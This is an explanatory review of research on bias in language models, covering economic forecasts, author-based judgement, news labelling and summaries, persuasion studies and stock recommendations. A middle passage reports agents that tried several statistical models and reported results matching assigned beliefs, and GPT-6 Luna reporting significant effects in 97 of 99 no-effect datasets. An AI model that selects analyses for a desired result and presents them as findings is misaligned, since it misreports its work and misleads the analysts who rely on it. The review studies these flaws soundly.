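Lee and colleagues reply that they drew on leading journals because each finding there has passed demanding review. They accept that this does not make the collection representative, since economists choose which questions to study and journals choose which results to publish. They also say their results do not reflect ideological preference alone, and that pretraining, fine-tuning and patterns in the literature may all contribute.

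### Trying to correct the models with an example

Lee and colleagues also tested whether including one worked example in the prompt changed the predictions. The example was a finding from a related area of economics that favoured either intervention or the market. If models simply followed the example's politics, a market example should have improved their accuracy on market findings.

Whether models were first given a market example or an intervention example had no consistent effect on their accuracy. For closed models, accuracy on market findings averaged 66.5% after a market example and 66.9% after an intervention example. On intervention findings, it averaged 63.5% after a market example and 67.5% after an intervention example. The effect varied widely between models. On market findings, Qwen 3 14B was 18.3 points more accurate with a market example than with an intervention example,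 while Claude Opus 4.6 was 11.2 points less accurate. Few cases had a suitable example, and the two kinds of example came with different cases, so some of these differences may be due to the questions.

Changing the instructions also made little difference. Across six versions without examples, including one that asked for an expert's view and two that changed the order of the options, the closed models' average gap stayed between 7.4 and 9.6 points. An analyst is therefore unlikely to remove the gap by rewording the request or adding one example from the other side.

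### Evidence from economists' opinions and newer models

The newest models tested had the smallest gaps, and in some the gap was reversed. Lee and colleagues suggest that the bias is changing from one generation to the next, so their averages are a poor guide to models released later in 2026.

In *Silicon Experts*, Gürdal and Torul (2026) used a different standard, the opinions of leading economists. They tested 15 models on 885 statements that the Clark Center had put to its panels. Ten of the 15 agreed slightly more with economists from Chicago and the Hoover Institution, who tend to favour markets, than with those from Harvard, MIT and Berkeley. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the difference was about two percentage points.

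The reasons the models gave seemed to lean the other way. Gürdal and Torul had Claude Sonnet 4.6 simulate the views of the market-oriented economist John Cochrane and the more interventionist Daron Acemoglu. On the 346 statements where the two simulations clearly disagreed, 14 of the 15 models gave reasons closer to the simulated Acemoglu's. The real economists might have answered differently, so this is weaker evidence than the votes. With or without it, the results do not fit a simple leftward bias in economic judgement.

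Models increasingly carry out whole analyses as agents that write and run code, which gives a political lean more chances to affect the result. In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026) told agents running Claude Sonnet 4.6 to hold either pro-immigration or anti-immigration beliefs. Both groups received the question and survey data from the experiment with 71 teams, and they tended to reach opposite conclusions. The agents tried different statistical models, then tended to report results that matched their assigned beliefs. In *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (2026), assigned roles also shifted the conclusions of agents based on four models.

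Newer models may be harder to push. Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich (2026), in *Inference After Coding Agents*, repeated the immigration experiment:

| Model | Anti-immigration agents reporting a significant negative effect | Pro-immigration agents reporting a significant positive effect |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 13 of 18 | 9 of 19 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | none | none |
| GPT-6 Luna | none | none |

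This shows that a political instruction that changed an older model's analysis can have no visible effect on its successor's. It does not test the bias that Lee and colleagues measured, because that bias was acquired in training rather than assigned by an instruction.

Gunsilius and colleagues found a different problem in the newer agents, which often reported effects where none existed. When asked for one compelling finding from each of 99 simulated datasets in which a job programme had no effect, GPT-6 Luna reported a statistically significant result for 97. Claude Opus 5.5 did so 54% of the time in a similar test.

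GPT-6 Luna did the same when Gunsilius and colleagues gave it data from a well-known 1994 minimum wage study of fast-food restaurants and asked for the most statistically compelling finding. It estimated that New Jersey's minimum wage increase had raised employment by about three workers per restaurant. When they ran it again on about 3,000 random subsets of the restaurants, it chose the same analysis in 12.6% of the subsets where that analysis gave a strong result, but in only 7.2% of the others. The agent had partly been selecting for a significant result, but a reader might attribute its pro-intervention conclusion to politics.

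### What a policy analyst can infer

The accuracy gap is not a reason to distrust answers that favour intervention. It measures how often a model is right given which side is correct, whereas an analyst knows only the model's answer. In the base-rate example, the imaginary model's pro-intervention answers are more reliable than its pro-market ones. Of its 507 pro-intervention answers, 74.6% are right, compared with 65.4% of its 371 pro-market answers.

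If each side were right on half the questions, the order would reverse, with the same model's intervention answers correct 68% of the time and its market answers 72%. An analyst would therefore need to know how often each side tends to be right in their field before correcting for the gap, and would need the model less if they knew that.

Models do badly when neither side is right, and this is a bigger weakness than the political gap. The published averages imply that closed models correctly answered about 21% of the 178 contested cases of this kind, and open models about 10%. Across all of EconCausal, models correctly predicted 19% of the results that showed no significant effect. A confident forecast that a rent cap will raise or lower construction may therefore be wrong because the effect is too small or too variable to detect.

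Adding a relevant study to the prompt can make a model's forecast worse. In another EconCausal test, models received a finding from one setting and had to predict the result in a second setting. In the 124 pairs where the two results differed, average accuracy was 55.8% without the first finding and 44.3% with it. An analyst who pastes in a study of a strict rent cap before asking about a mild one could easily get a forecast that repeats the strict cap's result.

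Asking a second model is only a limited check on the first. Gürdal and Torul found that two models chose the same answer 69.4% of the time, compared with 39.1% for two economists. The comparison is not quite fair, because the models almost never chose "strongly agree" and so had fewer ways to differ. But their answers were also more closely correlated than the economists' (0.65 against 0.37), so agreement between two providers' models is weaker confirmation than agreement between two experts.

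Analysts should also ask for the forecast separately from the recommendation, because a model can predict a policy's effects correctly and still weigh them differently than the analyst would. *Left Leaning Models* (Chupilkin, 2025) tested only the weighing, by supplying the forecasts. It asked GPT-4o mini to rate policies from 0 to 100 and varied seven predicted outcomes. High unemployment lowered the rating by 16 points and higher inequality by 14, while higher inflation lowered it by 7 and faster growth raised it by 3. Four other models also reacted most to unemployment.

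Chupilkin calls this a left-of-centre orientation, but the weights depend partly on the size of the changes he chose. Faster growth meant an extra 1.5 percentage points, for example, and higher inflation meant 5% instead of about 2%. He also had no human ratings of the same policies for comparison.

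## Effects on summarising, classifying and weighing sources

Much routine analysis involves tasks other than forecasting. An analyst may ask a model to judge how convincing an argument is, sort articles by political position or summarise a long report. Models show biases in all three tasks, but their answers to political questionnaires do not predict these biases well. Slanted output can also change readers' opinions and decisions.

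### Judging a statement by its author

*Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models* (Germani and Spitale, 2025) tested whether models judge the same text differently when its supposed author changes. Four models (OpenAI's o3-mini, DeepSeek Reasoner, Grok 2 and one from Mistral) each wrote 50 statements on each of 24 subjects, such as lockdowns, healthcare and Taiwan's sovereignty. Every model then rated its agreement with all 4,800 statements under ten conditions, producing 192,000 ratings. The prompt named no author in one condition, and in the others credited the statement to "a person", to a person from France, China or the United States, to an unspecified language model, or to one of the four models by name.

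When the prompt named no author, average agreement was above 90% for every pairing of rater and writer. Germani and Spitale conclude that the models hold similar views and that talk of "woke" or nationalist AI is premature. But the models wrote the statements themselves, and all four endorsed universal access to healthcare, so high agreement could also reflect a shared lean. The main exception was Taiwan's sovereignty, where DeepSeek's agreement averaged 92% with its own statements but only 56% with Grok 2's.

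Crediting the statements to "a person from China" lowered agreement in all four models. DeepSeek changed most, by 6.2 percentage points across all subjects. The drops were larger on international politics, which covered Taiwan and the wars in Ukraine and Gaza:

| Model | Change in agreement when the author was "a person from China" |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek Reasoner | −24.4 points |
| Grok 2 | −14.2 points |
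| Mistral | −4.5 points (not statistically significant) |
| o3-mini | −2.6 points |

In one case, DeepSeek rated a statement supporting Taiwan's independence 85% when it was attributed to "a person" and 0% when it was attributed to "a person from China". It reasoned that a Chinese person should be expected to support the One China principle. Similarly, Grok 2 rated an argument for public healthcare 95% when it was attributed to "a person" and 0% when it was attributed to "a person from the USA".

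Germani and Spitale suggest that a model infers what someone from a given country would be expected to believe and marks down statements that depart from it. This explanation fits their examples better than "anti-Chinese bias", their name for the main pattern. They did not find that DeepSeek marked down Chinese authors on environmental topics, and on Gaza it agreed slightly more with Chinese authors.

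This habit could mislead an analyst. A model might rate a Chinese economist who criticises Beijing's property policy lower than a French economist who makes the same argument, although criticism from an unexpected source is often more informative. Analysts have good reasons to consider who wrote something. A landlords' association has an interest in the rent cap debate, so its figures deserve a closer check, but that doesn't affect whether its argument is valid.

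More recent models also treat countries unequally. *Poli-Bias* (Abboud, Djuhera and colleagues, 2026) tested seven freely downloadable models on 5,600 pairs of invented conflict scenarios. The scenarios in each pair differed only in which country attacked the other. A grader model scored the difference between the two answers from 0 to 15. Because long answers always differ somewhat, the researchers used fictional countries and real ones without recent conflicts as a baseline. All seven models' answers differed more than this baseline when the countries were in conflict or political tension, by between 0.5 points (Google's Gemma 4 31B) and 2.1 points (Alibaba's Qwen3.5 122B). In some models, much of the difference arose because they refused the task, or rejected the scenario as false, for only one of the two scenarios in a pair.

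In Germani and Spitale's study, labelling a text as AI-written typically changed agreement ratings by less than one percentage point. Such labels can matter more when a model has to choose between texts. In *The human-authorship halo* (2025), 13 models had to pick the passage that better matched a literary style. When the labels correctly showed which passage was AI-written, the models chose that passage only 29.8% of the time. People's choices shifted in the same direction, but less.

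### Labelling the politics of news articles

*Political Alignment in Large Language Models* tested whether a model's political position on questionnaires predicts its errors in classifying news articles. The researchers gave 26 models the Political Compass Test and two similar questionnaires, ten times each. The models then read the headline and opening paragraph of 1,063 news articles and rated each article on a seven-point scale from −3 (far left) to +3 (far right). The researchers compared these ratings with labels from Ground News, which combines several organisations' ratings of news outlets.

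On average, the models' labels were 0.26 points further left than the reference labels. The models also recognised far-left articles much more accurately than far-right ones.

A model's questionnaire position did not significantly predict these errors. A model's average error on right-leaning articles rose by only 0.006 points for each point further right it scored on the Political Compass economic scale (p = 0.855). Models that scored as more culturally progressive tended to have a smaller gap between their errors on far-right and far-left articles (p = 0.066). If a progressive lean caused the gap, the gap should have been larger in those models.

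The test could still have missed a modest effect. The published figures imply a margin of error of about 0.07 around the estimate of 0.006. Two models three points apart on the economic scale could therefore differ by about 0.2 points in their average error. More importantly, nearly all the models were in the same left-libertarian quarter of the chart, so comparing them cannot show whether their common lean causes common errors.

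Another weakness is that the reference labels rate outlets rather than individual articles. If a right-wing outlet publishes a neutral report on interest rates, the report is still labelled "right", and a model that correctly calls it centrist is marked wrong. Even so, the result is consistent with *Navigating the digital spectrum*, where political personas had only a modest effect on hate speech labels.

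The direction of labelling errors can also depend on an article's subject. In *A Multifaceted Analysis of Social Biases in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Mao and Cambria (2025) had versions of Qwen, DeepSeek, Gemini and GPT label articles as left, centre or right. The paper scores the models' errors from −1 (all leftward) to +1 (all rightward). GPT scored +0.48 on elections but −0.09 on race, and Gemini scored +0.15 on elections but −0.61 on race.

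The scoring rule makes these numbers hard to interpret. By the paper's definition, calling a right-wing article "centre" is a leftward error, but calling a left-wing article "centre" is not a rightward one. A model that answers "centre" too often will therefore seem to err to the left, and Gemini wrongly answered "centre" more often than the other three models.

Models from different providers can also differ in ways that have little to do with left and right. *When Federal Agencies Pick AI Vendors, They Are Buying Different Policy Interpretations* (Carvão, Adler and colleagues, 2026) tested several commercial models with the same checklist for analysing AI policies. They had to divide each policy's weight among five dimensions, such as national security and civil rights. Grok typically put more than 70% of the weight on one dimension, while ChatGPT and Claude were more than twice as likely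 to recognise several goals.

One document was a Biden administration rule on which countries could obtain advanced American AI. ChatGPT and Claude identified its cybersecurity safeguards and audit requirements, but Grok treated it mainly as an export control. An analyst who relied on Grok to list a company's obligations under the rule could have missed some of them. However, there is no agreed correct way to weight a policy's purposes, and one purpose may be dominant.

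### Summarising the news

In a separate test, Zhang and colleagues asked the same four model families for neutral summaries of 1,018 political news reports from centrist outlets. They then measured numerically whether each summary was closer in meaning to a left-wing or a right-wing outlet's report of the same event, much as Arbabi and Kerschbaum compared texts in their study of DeepSeek's answers.

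All four models were nearly balanced. Gemini's summaries were closer in meaning to the right-wing reports than the other models' were, but only by 0.003 to 0.005 on a scale where 1 means identical meaning. A reader would be unlikely to notice the difference.

Similarity to an outlet is also a weak measure of slant, because it depends on which facts a text covers, its length and its vocabulary, as well as which side it favours. "The cap would reduce building" and "the cap would not reduce building" could get very similar scores, although they support opposite conclusions. If the right-wing report is short and factual, almost any brief summary will resemble it.

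The measure also leaves out the slant of the original article. Suppose a centrist report has a similarity of 0.82 to the left-wing report and 0.84 to the right-wing one. A summary that scores 0.81 and 0.83 looks right-leaning even though the model has added no slant.

Xia, Batorski and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Powered Browsers Are Broadly Accurate News Summarizers That Reduce Political Bias*, avoided these problems by comparing each summary with its source. They collected 41,331 summaries of 13,777 articles from the tools built into Google Chrome, Microsoft Edge and Perplexity's Comet, and had a language model rate the slant of both texts. The summary was less slanted than the source for 28% of left-leaning articles and 33% of right-leaning ones. Summaries of neutral articles were also neutral 95% of the time.

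Edge toned down 53% of right-leaning articles but only 34% of left-leaning ones, while Chrome and Comet treated the two sides about equally. Accuracy and even-handedness need separate tests, because Edge's summaries were also the most accurate, with 88% of their sentences fully supported by the source, compared with 77% for Chrome.

All three browsers removed praise of Republicans more often than criticism of them. Averaged across the browsers, 41% of the 835 pro-Republican articles got a neutral summary, compared with 23% of the 4,203 anti-Republican ones. Summarising would therefore raise the ratio of anti-Republican to pro-Republican pieces from about five to one to about 6.6 to one, leaving aside the few neutral articles whose summaries took a side. Someone who read only the summaries would see coverage that was milder but less evenly balanced between the parties.

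Xia and colleagues suggest that the asymmetry may come from how the articles express their views. For example, criticism may be in the facts of a court case, which a summary has to keep, while praise may be in adjectives, which it can drop.

Readers may also notice less change than the scores suggest. *Can AI Debias the News?* (2026) used OpenAI's o3-mini to soften the wording of opinion articles from the left-leaning broadcaster MSNBC. Conservative readers simulated by the same model responded to the new wording, but real conservatives did not distinguish between the two versions. The researchers suggest that people may react more to how an article frames its argument than to individual words.

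### Whether slanted output changes decisions

A summary can affect a decision even when the subject isn't political. *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content* (2025) found that models changed the sentiment of the source text in 26% of cases. People were 32% more likely to buy a product after reading a model's summary of a review than after reading the review itself.

*Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making* (Fisher, Feng and colleagues, 2024) tested how a model's political bias affected 299 American Democrats and Republicans. Each participant chatted with a version of GPT-3.5 that hidden instructions had made liberal, conservative or neutral. In one task, participants gave their opinions on little-known subjects, such as multifamily housing, before and after the chat. In the other, they acted as a mayor dividing a budget between four areas, asked the model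 for feedback and then revised their budget.

Compared with the neutral model, the conservative model multiplied Democrats' odds of a more conservative change of opinion by about 2.7 on conservative subjects. On liberal subjects, it multiplied those odds by about four for both parties. The liberal model had no additional effect on liberal subjects, where even the neutral model had moved people to the left.

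In the budget task, people changed their plans most when the model opposed their party:

| Area | Democrats with the conservative model | Republicans with the liberal model |
|---|---|---|
| Public safety | +3.0 points | −6.6 points |
| Veterans | +5.5 points | −1.8 points |
| Education | −5.7 points | +5.0 points |
| Welfare | −2.7 points | +3.4 points |

Four of these eight changes differed significantly from the changes people made with the neutral model. The biased models used much the same persuasion techniques as the neutral one but stressed different considerations, such as citizens' safety or a fairer society, which is slant as defined earlier.

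These results show the effects of deliberate bias. Shu, Karell and colleagues (2026), in *How latent and prompting biases in AI-generated historical narratives influence opinions*, tested a model's ordinary slant. They gave 1,912 Americans accounts of a 1919 general strike and the student protests of 1968, from Wikipedia or GPT-4o, and then asked their opinions on related issues. On a scale from 1 (extremely conservative) to 5 (extremely liberal), the average opinion was 3.47 after Wikipedia, 3.57 after GPT-4o's default summaries and 3.67 after summaries that the researchers had deliberately made liberal.

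The default effect is small, at 0.14 standard deviations, but about half the size of the deliberate one. The GPT-4o summaries were factually accurate, so fact-checking would not have revealed the slant. But Wikipedia is only one possible reference point, and the experiment does not show which text was fairer.

In Fisher and colleagues' study, knowledge of AI gave participants little clear protection against a model's bias. Democrats who said they knew more about AI than most people changed their opinions less on conservative subjects, but the other results were weak or absent. Because the researchers could not assign knowledge at random, something else about these people may explain the difference. About 54% of participants who used a biased model recognised that it was biased, but it influenced them about as much as it influenced the others.

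An explicit warning of bias beforehand has a clearer effect. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, had GPT-4.1 argue with 2,144 Americans about an economic belief that most academic economists reject, such as that rent control is beneficial. Agreement with the belief fell by 1.20 points on a five-point scale among people who had no warning, and by 0.86 points, or 28% less, among those who had first read that ChatGPT was biased against their party.

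In that experiment, the model argued for the economists' view, so the warning made people less likely to accept a correction. A general warning can make readers resist good advice as well as bad. Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, found a more useful effect in a simulated medical setting. Stressing how often the AI was wrong, instead of how often it was right, made people less likely to follow its incorrect suggestions.

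The participants in the three political experiments were members of the public. Professional analysts may know enough to notice what a summary omits, but they may also have less time to read the original, so the effects on them could be smaller or larger. Finding out would require an experiment with working analysts.

### How far a lean carries over

A model that leans one way on a political test usually leans the same way on similar tests. In *Political Alignment in Large Language Models*, the models' economic scores on the three questionnaires correlated at 0.91 to 0.92. The social scores were less consistent. The Political Compass social axis correlated at 0.72 with a measure of cultural progressivism but at only 0.03 with another questionnaire's measure of authority. A "libertarian" score on that axis is therefore weak evidence that a model would object to, say, more police powers.

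The link is much weaker between different tasks. Questionnaire positions did not predict labelling errors, and in Barmettler's Swiss study those positions correlated at only −0.25 with the direction of the same models' referendum votes. DeepSeek marked Chinese authors down more than any other model did, even though it supports Chinese positions.

A model's questionnaire answers match the slant of its writing more closely when it writes without a source text. GPT-4o leans left on questionnaires, and Shu and colleagues found that it also tended to give liberal accounts of many other historical events. One possible reason is that a model chooses what to include when it writes from memory, but has to work with the article's contents when it summarises. This would also explain why the browser summaries seldom added slant to neutral articles. But the studies used different models and measures.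 A direct test would have one model describe the same events with and without a source text.

An analyst can avoid relying on this link by testing the task itself. Informationsdienst Wissenschaft, a German science news service, published advice, based on Germani and Spitale's study, that includes asking the same question with and without the source's name. A property fund that uses a model to screen research on rent caps could credit each of 50 papers first to a landlords' association and then to a tenants' union, and compare the ratings. A consistent difference would show that the name affects the screening, whatever the model's score on a questionnaire.

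## Preferences for companies, sectors and countries in financial analysis

A model that rates an argument lower because of its author's nationality might also rate a share higher or lower because of the company's name. An analyst would find this hard to spot, since a recommendation to buy Apple could rest on its accounts or on a general preference for famous technology companies. Researchers have tried to separate these two causes by controlling the evidence a model is given. They found clear preferences that differ between models, but most have no obvious connection with politics.

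### Equal arguments to buy and to sell

*Your AI, Not Your View* (Lee, Seo and colleagues, 2025) tested six models for hidden preferences by giving them balanced evidence about 427 companies. All the companies had stayed in the S&P 500, an index of large US companies, for five years. For each one, Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote equal numbers of arguments to buy and to sell the shares, with every argument predicting a 5% rise or fall in the price to match. The tested model read both sides and had to answer "buy" or "sell".

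The researchers asked ten times about each company, shuffling the order of the arguments, and turned the answers into a score:

Score = (buy answers − sell answers) / (buy answers + sell answers)

Eight buys and two sells give a score of 0.6, and five of each give zero. The table shows the average scores for four of the 11 sectors, and for the largest and smallest quarters of the companies by market value:

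| Model | Technology | Energy | Financial services | Everyday consumer goods | Largest companies | Smallest companies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.91 | 0.93 | 0.79 | 0.74 | 0.89 | 0.84 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.92 | 0.80 | 0.64 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.66 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.52 | 0.51 | 0.23 | 0.27 | 0.44 | 0.29 |
| Qwen3 235B | 0.50 | 0.37 | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.40 | 0.17 |
| Mistral Small | 0.38 | 0.27 | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.28 | 0.10 |
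| GPT-4.1 | 0.13 | 0.04 | −0.14 | −0.23 | 0.09 | −0.16 |

Technology scored highest with every model except Llama, which scored energy slightly higher. All six models also scored the largest companies above the smallest. But scores varied much more between models than between sectors. DeepSeek chose to buy technology shares 96% of the time and GPT-4.1 about 57%. Even Llama's lowest-scoring sector scored far above GPT-4.1's highest, so switching provider would change an analyst's results more than switching sector.

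The models' shared preference for technology is less certain than the differences between them, because the arguments they read were matched only in number and in the price change they predicted. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote all the arguments, and it may have made a more convincing case for buying technology companies than for buying food manufacturers. That could produce the same preference in all six models, but it would not easily explain why DeepSeek and GPT-4.1 reached such different verdicts.

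Lee, Seo and colleagues also tested whether the models preferred momentum or contrarian investing. A momentum investor buys shares that have recently risen, expecting the trend to continue, and a contrarian buys shares that have fallen, expecting a recovery. When given opposing arguments based on the two styles, all six models chose the contrarian side more often, though the difference was slight for Gemini.

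This seems to conflict with earlier research, which *Debiasing LLMs by Fine-tuning* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) summarises as showing that models extrapolate, expecting past trends to continue. The difference may be due to the tasks. A model could extend a trend when it forecasts from past data and still find a written case for a recovery more persuasive.

### When the contrary evidence is stronger

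The researchers then made the evidence unequal. In one version, a model that tended to buy might receive two arguments to buy and three to sell. If it decided by adding up the predicted price changes, it would get 10% − 15% = −5% and sell. The researchers recorded the flip rate, the share of trials in which the model went against its usual preference.

When models read only contrary arguments, they flipped nearly every time. When they also read any supporting argument, they flipped far less often, even though most of the arguments were still contrary. In another version, the two sides had equal numbers of arguments, but the contrary ones predicted a bigger price change. Even when the contrary arguments predicted a 15% move and the supporting ones predicted 5%, most models flipped less than 60% of the time.

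Lee, Seo and colleagues found that models with stronger preferences were less likely to flip their answers when given contrary evidence, but part of this pattern comes from how flips are counted. With balanced evidence, DeepSeek answered "sell" for 4% of technology shares and GPT-4.1 for about 43%. If every "sell" counts as a flip, GPT-4.1's flip rate is about 39 percentage points higher than DeepSeek's before either model sees contrary evidence. The increase in "sell" answers from each model's own baseline would be a fairer measure of how well it responds to evidence.

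A model's certainty also did not reliably reflect the strength of the evidence. DeepSeek's certainty was very high when the arguments were balanced and fell sharply when most of them opposed its preference. GPT-4.1's certainty instead rose when most of the arguments opposed its preference, which is more sensible. Newer models that reason at length may behave differently again, because they can count the arguments on each side.

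### What a company's name adds to a score

Analysts often use models to rate sentiment, meaning how good or bad a piece of text is for a company. *Evaluating Company-specific Biases in Financial Sentiment Analysis using Large Language Models* (Nakagawa, Hirano and Fujimoto, 2024) defines company-specific bias as the sentiment score with the company's name in the prompt minus the score without it.

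Suppose a model rates a text about a carmaker whose sales rose by 4% but whose market share slipped. On a scale from 1 (bad) to 5 (good), it gives the text 3 when the company is unnamed and 4 when the prompt adds that the company is Nissan. The company-specific bias is 4 − 3 = +1. If the model had given 2 with the name, the bias would have been −1.

The researchers applied this to about 10,000 passages from the earnings reports of companies listed in Tokyo between 2019 and 2023. These are the shares of passages whose score changed, worked out from the published counts:

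| Model | Name raised the score | Name lowered the score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 13.0% | 4.8% |
| GPT-3.5 | 15.7% | 16.9% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 7.5% | 8.8% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 7.3% | 4.2% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 8.4% | 4.5% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 3.0% | 16.2% |

Nearly all the score changes were one point. Names mostly raised the scores given by one Claude model and lowered those given by the other, so the direction did not depend on the provider. GPT-4o tended to raise the scores of companies whose shares had recently risen, while GPT-3.5 tended to lower them. Nakagawa and colleagues describe GPT-3.5 as harsher on small companies, but their table shows that the companies whose scores it raised were smaller on average than those whose scores it lowered.

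Some of the one-point changes may be random. The researchers would have needed to send the same prompt repeatedly to find out how often a score changes with no name added. The test could also miss some bias because a passage can identify the company even without the added name, as in the paper's example, which mentions "the Nissan Group".

Including a company's name might change a score for a good reason, if the model knows something useful about the company. To test this, the researchers compared later share returns, adjusted for general market movements. For GPT-3.5, companies whose scores rose when the name was included returned 1.4 percentage points more over 60 trading days than those whose scores fell. However, only three of the 28 comparisons, which covered seven models and four periods, were significant at the 10% level. Chance would produce about that many, so the returns don't show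 whether including the name made the scores better or worse.

### Apple, Microsoft and other large companies

When people ask models what to buy without supplying any arguments, the models tend to name the same few products. *Exposing Product Bias in LLM Investment Recommendation* (Zhi, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested seven models with 16,200 prompts, sent five times each. The prompts covered shares, funds, cryptocurrencies, savings accounts and mixed portfolios, and varied details such as the user's budget and risk tolerance. Among shares, the models consistently favoured Apple and Microsoft. Asking the models to avoid bias did not remove it.

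The researchers measured concentration with the Gini index, which economists use to measure income inequality. The index is zero if a model recommends every product on its list equally often and approaches 1 if nearly all its recommendations go to a few. If a model recommends one share 97 times and three others once each, the index is 0.72, close to the maximum of 0.75 for four products. The index for the amounts the models told users to invest in shares averaged 0.95 and ranged from 0.91 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 0.98 for GPT-3.5.

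The index is a flawed measure of bias because it counts only the products a model mentions at least once. A model that recommended only Apple and Microsoft, equally often, would get a perfect score of zero. The number of different products a model names also matters, and it varied widely. Claude 3.5 Sonnet named 2,961 different shares, while Gemini 1.5 Flash named 278.

Sound advice can also produce a high index. Many financial advisers would recommend a fund that holds every US share in proportion to its market value, and such a fund puts much of its money into a few very large companies. It is more useful to compare a model's recommendations with each company's share of the market. If Apple made up 6% of the market and 20% of a model's recommended investments, the model would have a preference that needed explaining.

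*Uncovering Representation Bias for Investment Decisions in Open-Source Large Language Models* (Dimino, Saxena and colleagues, 2025) investigates which company features are behind such preferences. The researchers asked four Qwen models to choose the better investment from pairs drawn from about 150 US companies. They presented each pair in both orders, three times. They calculated each company's score from the probabilities the model gave to the two possible answers, which show how strongly it preferred one company.

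Scores rose most consistently with market value, the number of shares and free cash flow, the cash left after running costs and investments. Profitability and growth mattered less. When the prompt asked specifically about a company's fundamentals, the correlation with free cash flow was between 0.50 and 0.57. Scores also tended to be lower for companies whose shares swing more with the market.

The Qwen models seem to have responded more to a company's size or fame than to how well it was run. Free cash flow predicted their scores better than profit margins or returns on investors' money did. Free cash flow is an amount of money, so larger companies usually have more of it, while margins and returns don't grow with size in this way. A model that knows nothing else might still reasonably prefer large companies with plenty of cash, because they are less likely to fail.

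Caution about small companies doesn't justify forecasting higher returns for large ones, because investors already know that Apple is a strong company and its share price reflects this. To separate a sensible preference for large companies from a preference for familiar ones, researchers could invent pairs of companies whose accounts differ only in size. Neither name would be familiar, so a preference for the larger company would have to come from its size.

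### ChatGPT and DeepSeek on Chinese companies

The strongest evidence that financial forecasts differ between providers concerns China. *When LLMs Go Abroad* (Cao, Wang and Yi, 2026) compares OpenAI's GPT-4.1, which it calls ChatGPT, with DeepSeek R1 on 4,978 companies listed in Shanghai and Shenzhen. Both models had training data up to about mid-2024. For each company, each model forecast the share price and earnings per share (profit divided by the number of shares) for 31 December 2024 and wrote a short description of the business. The researchers scored the tone of each description by counting positive and negative financial words.

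ChatGPT was more optimistic on all three tasks. Its price forecasts were 2.42 yuan higher on average, a gap equal to about 12.5% of the average actual price. Its earnings forecasts were 0.40 yuan a share higher, and its descriptions were more positive. The researchers call this foreign bias, in contrast to the home bias of human investors, who tend to favour companies from their own country.

DeepSeek supports China's side on political questions, yet it was more cautious about Chinese shares than the US model. Hostility to China in the US model, or favouritism towards Chinese companies in DeepSeek, would have produced the opposite result. Political lean would therefore have been a poor guide to which model was more bullish.

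ChatGPT's forecasts were also less accurate. Its average error on share prices was about 12% larger than DeepSeek's, though neither model did well. Zhang (2026), in a conference response also titled *When LLMs Go Abroad*, calculates that DeepSeek's average price error was about 8.8 yuan, more than 40% of the average forecast. The original paper reports that ChatGPT's error on earnings was 68% larger than DeepSeek's, but this figure deserves less weight. It implies that DeepSeek's average error was about 2.7 yuan a share, more than four times the average company's actual earnings, so a few extreme cases may have driven the result.

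The accuracy comparison also rests on a single date. The published averages imply a mean forecast of about 22.0 yuan for ChatGPT and 19.6 for DeepSeek, compared with an actual mean of 19.3. If Chinese shares had ended the year 14% higher, ChatGPT's average would have been almost exactly right. Zhang recommends repeating the test for other periods and with other American and Chinese models, since one model from each country cannot represent all of that country's models.

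### Tests with Chinese news and invented companies

Cao and colleagues argue that ChatGPT was optimistic about Chinese companies because it had seen too little news about them. Between mid-2022 and mid-2024, the average company in their sample appeared in about 27 articles from Chinese media but fewer than two from US media. The Chinese coverage was also more negative overall, so a model trained mainly on English text could have missed much of the bad news.

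If so, ChatGPT's optimism should depend on which news was missing. For each company, the researchers measured how far its bad news was concentrated in Chinese media:

Gap = (Chinese negative articles − US negative articles) / (Chinese negative articles + US negative articles)

With nine negative articles in China and one in the United States, the gap in bad news is (9 − 1)/10, or 0.8. The gap in good news is calculated similarly. In the statistical model, ChatGPT's price forecast was about 3 yuan above DeepSeek's when bad news appeared almost entirely in Chinese media, and about 0.7 yuan below it when good news did. A fixed attitude to China, whether friendly or hostile, would not produce this reversal.

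A more direct test added summaries of Chinese news articles about each company to both models' prompts. ChatGPT's price forecasts fell by about 3.2 yuan, DeepSeek's hardly changed, and the remaining difference was too small to distinguish from chance. Other changes to the test reduced the difference without removing it:

| Version of the test | ChatGPT's average price forecast minus DeepSeek's |
|---|---|
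| Original | +2.42 yuan |
| Prompts in Mandarin | +1.52 yuan |
| Forecast for 12 months ahead | +1.85 yuan |
| GPT-5 nano in place of GPT-4.1 | +1.66 yuan |
| Web search switched on | +0.53 yuan |
| Chinese news summaries in the prompt | −0.80 yuan (not significant) |

The researchers also invented 100 companies with Chinese-sounding names. If fine-tuning had taught ChatGPT to be positive about anything Chinese, it should have been more optimistic about these too, but the two models' forecasts did not differ significantly. Zhang objects that both models still produced forecasts for companies that don't exist, which suggests that their forecasts may not depend much on information about the company. This is a fair criticism of the forecasts' quality, but it weakens the comparison less, because the difference between the models appeared only for companies they could have read about. With only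 100 invented companies, however, the test could have missed a modest effect of the names.

The news test is the most persuasive, but it has a weakness too. Both models were told to judge the company from the supplied articles, and two models working from the same text will tend to agree whatever made them differ before. DeepSeek's stability is therefore stronger evidence than the models' agreement, because its forecasts would have changed little if it had already learned most of what the articles contained.

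The missing information may have been the current share price rather than news. The original prompt gave only a company's name and stock market code, so each model had to recall the price before predicting where it would go. If a model used an old, higher price, its forecast would look optimistic even if it wasn't based on the company's prospects. Giving both models the latest price would show how much of the difference comes from outdated prices.

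Another possible explanation is that ChatGPT is worse at forecasting. That would explain larger errors, but not why its forecasts were too high on average. For 5,844 US companies, the two models' forecasts and descriptions showed no significant difference. General optimism about shares is also an unlikely cause, because GPT-4.1 was the least likely of the six models to buy US shares in the test by Lee, Seo and colleagues, and DeepSeek V3 was among the most likely. However, that test used a different DeepSeek model and a different task.

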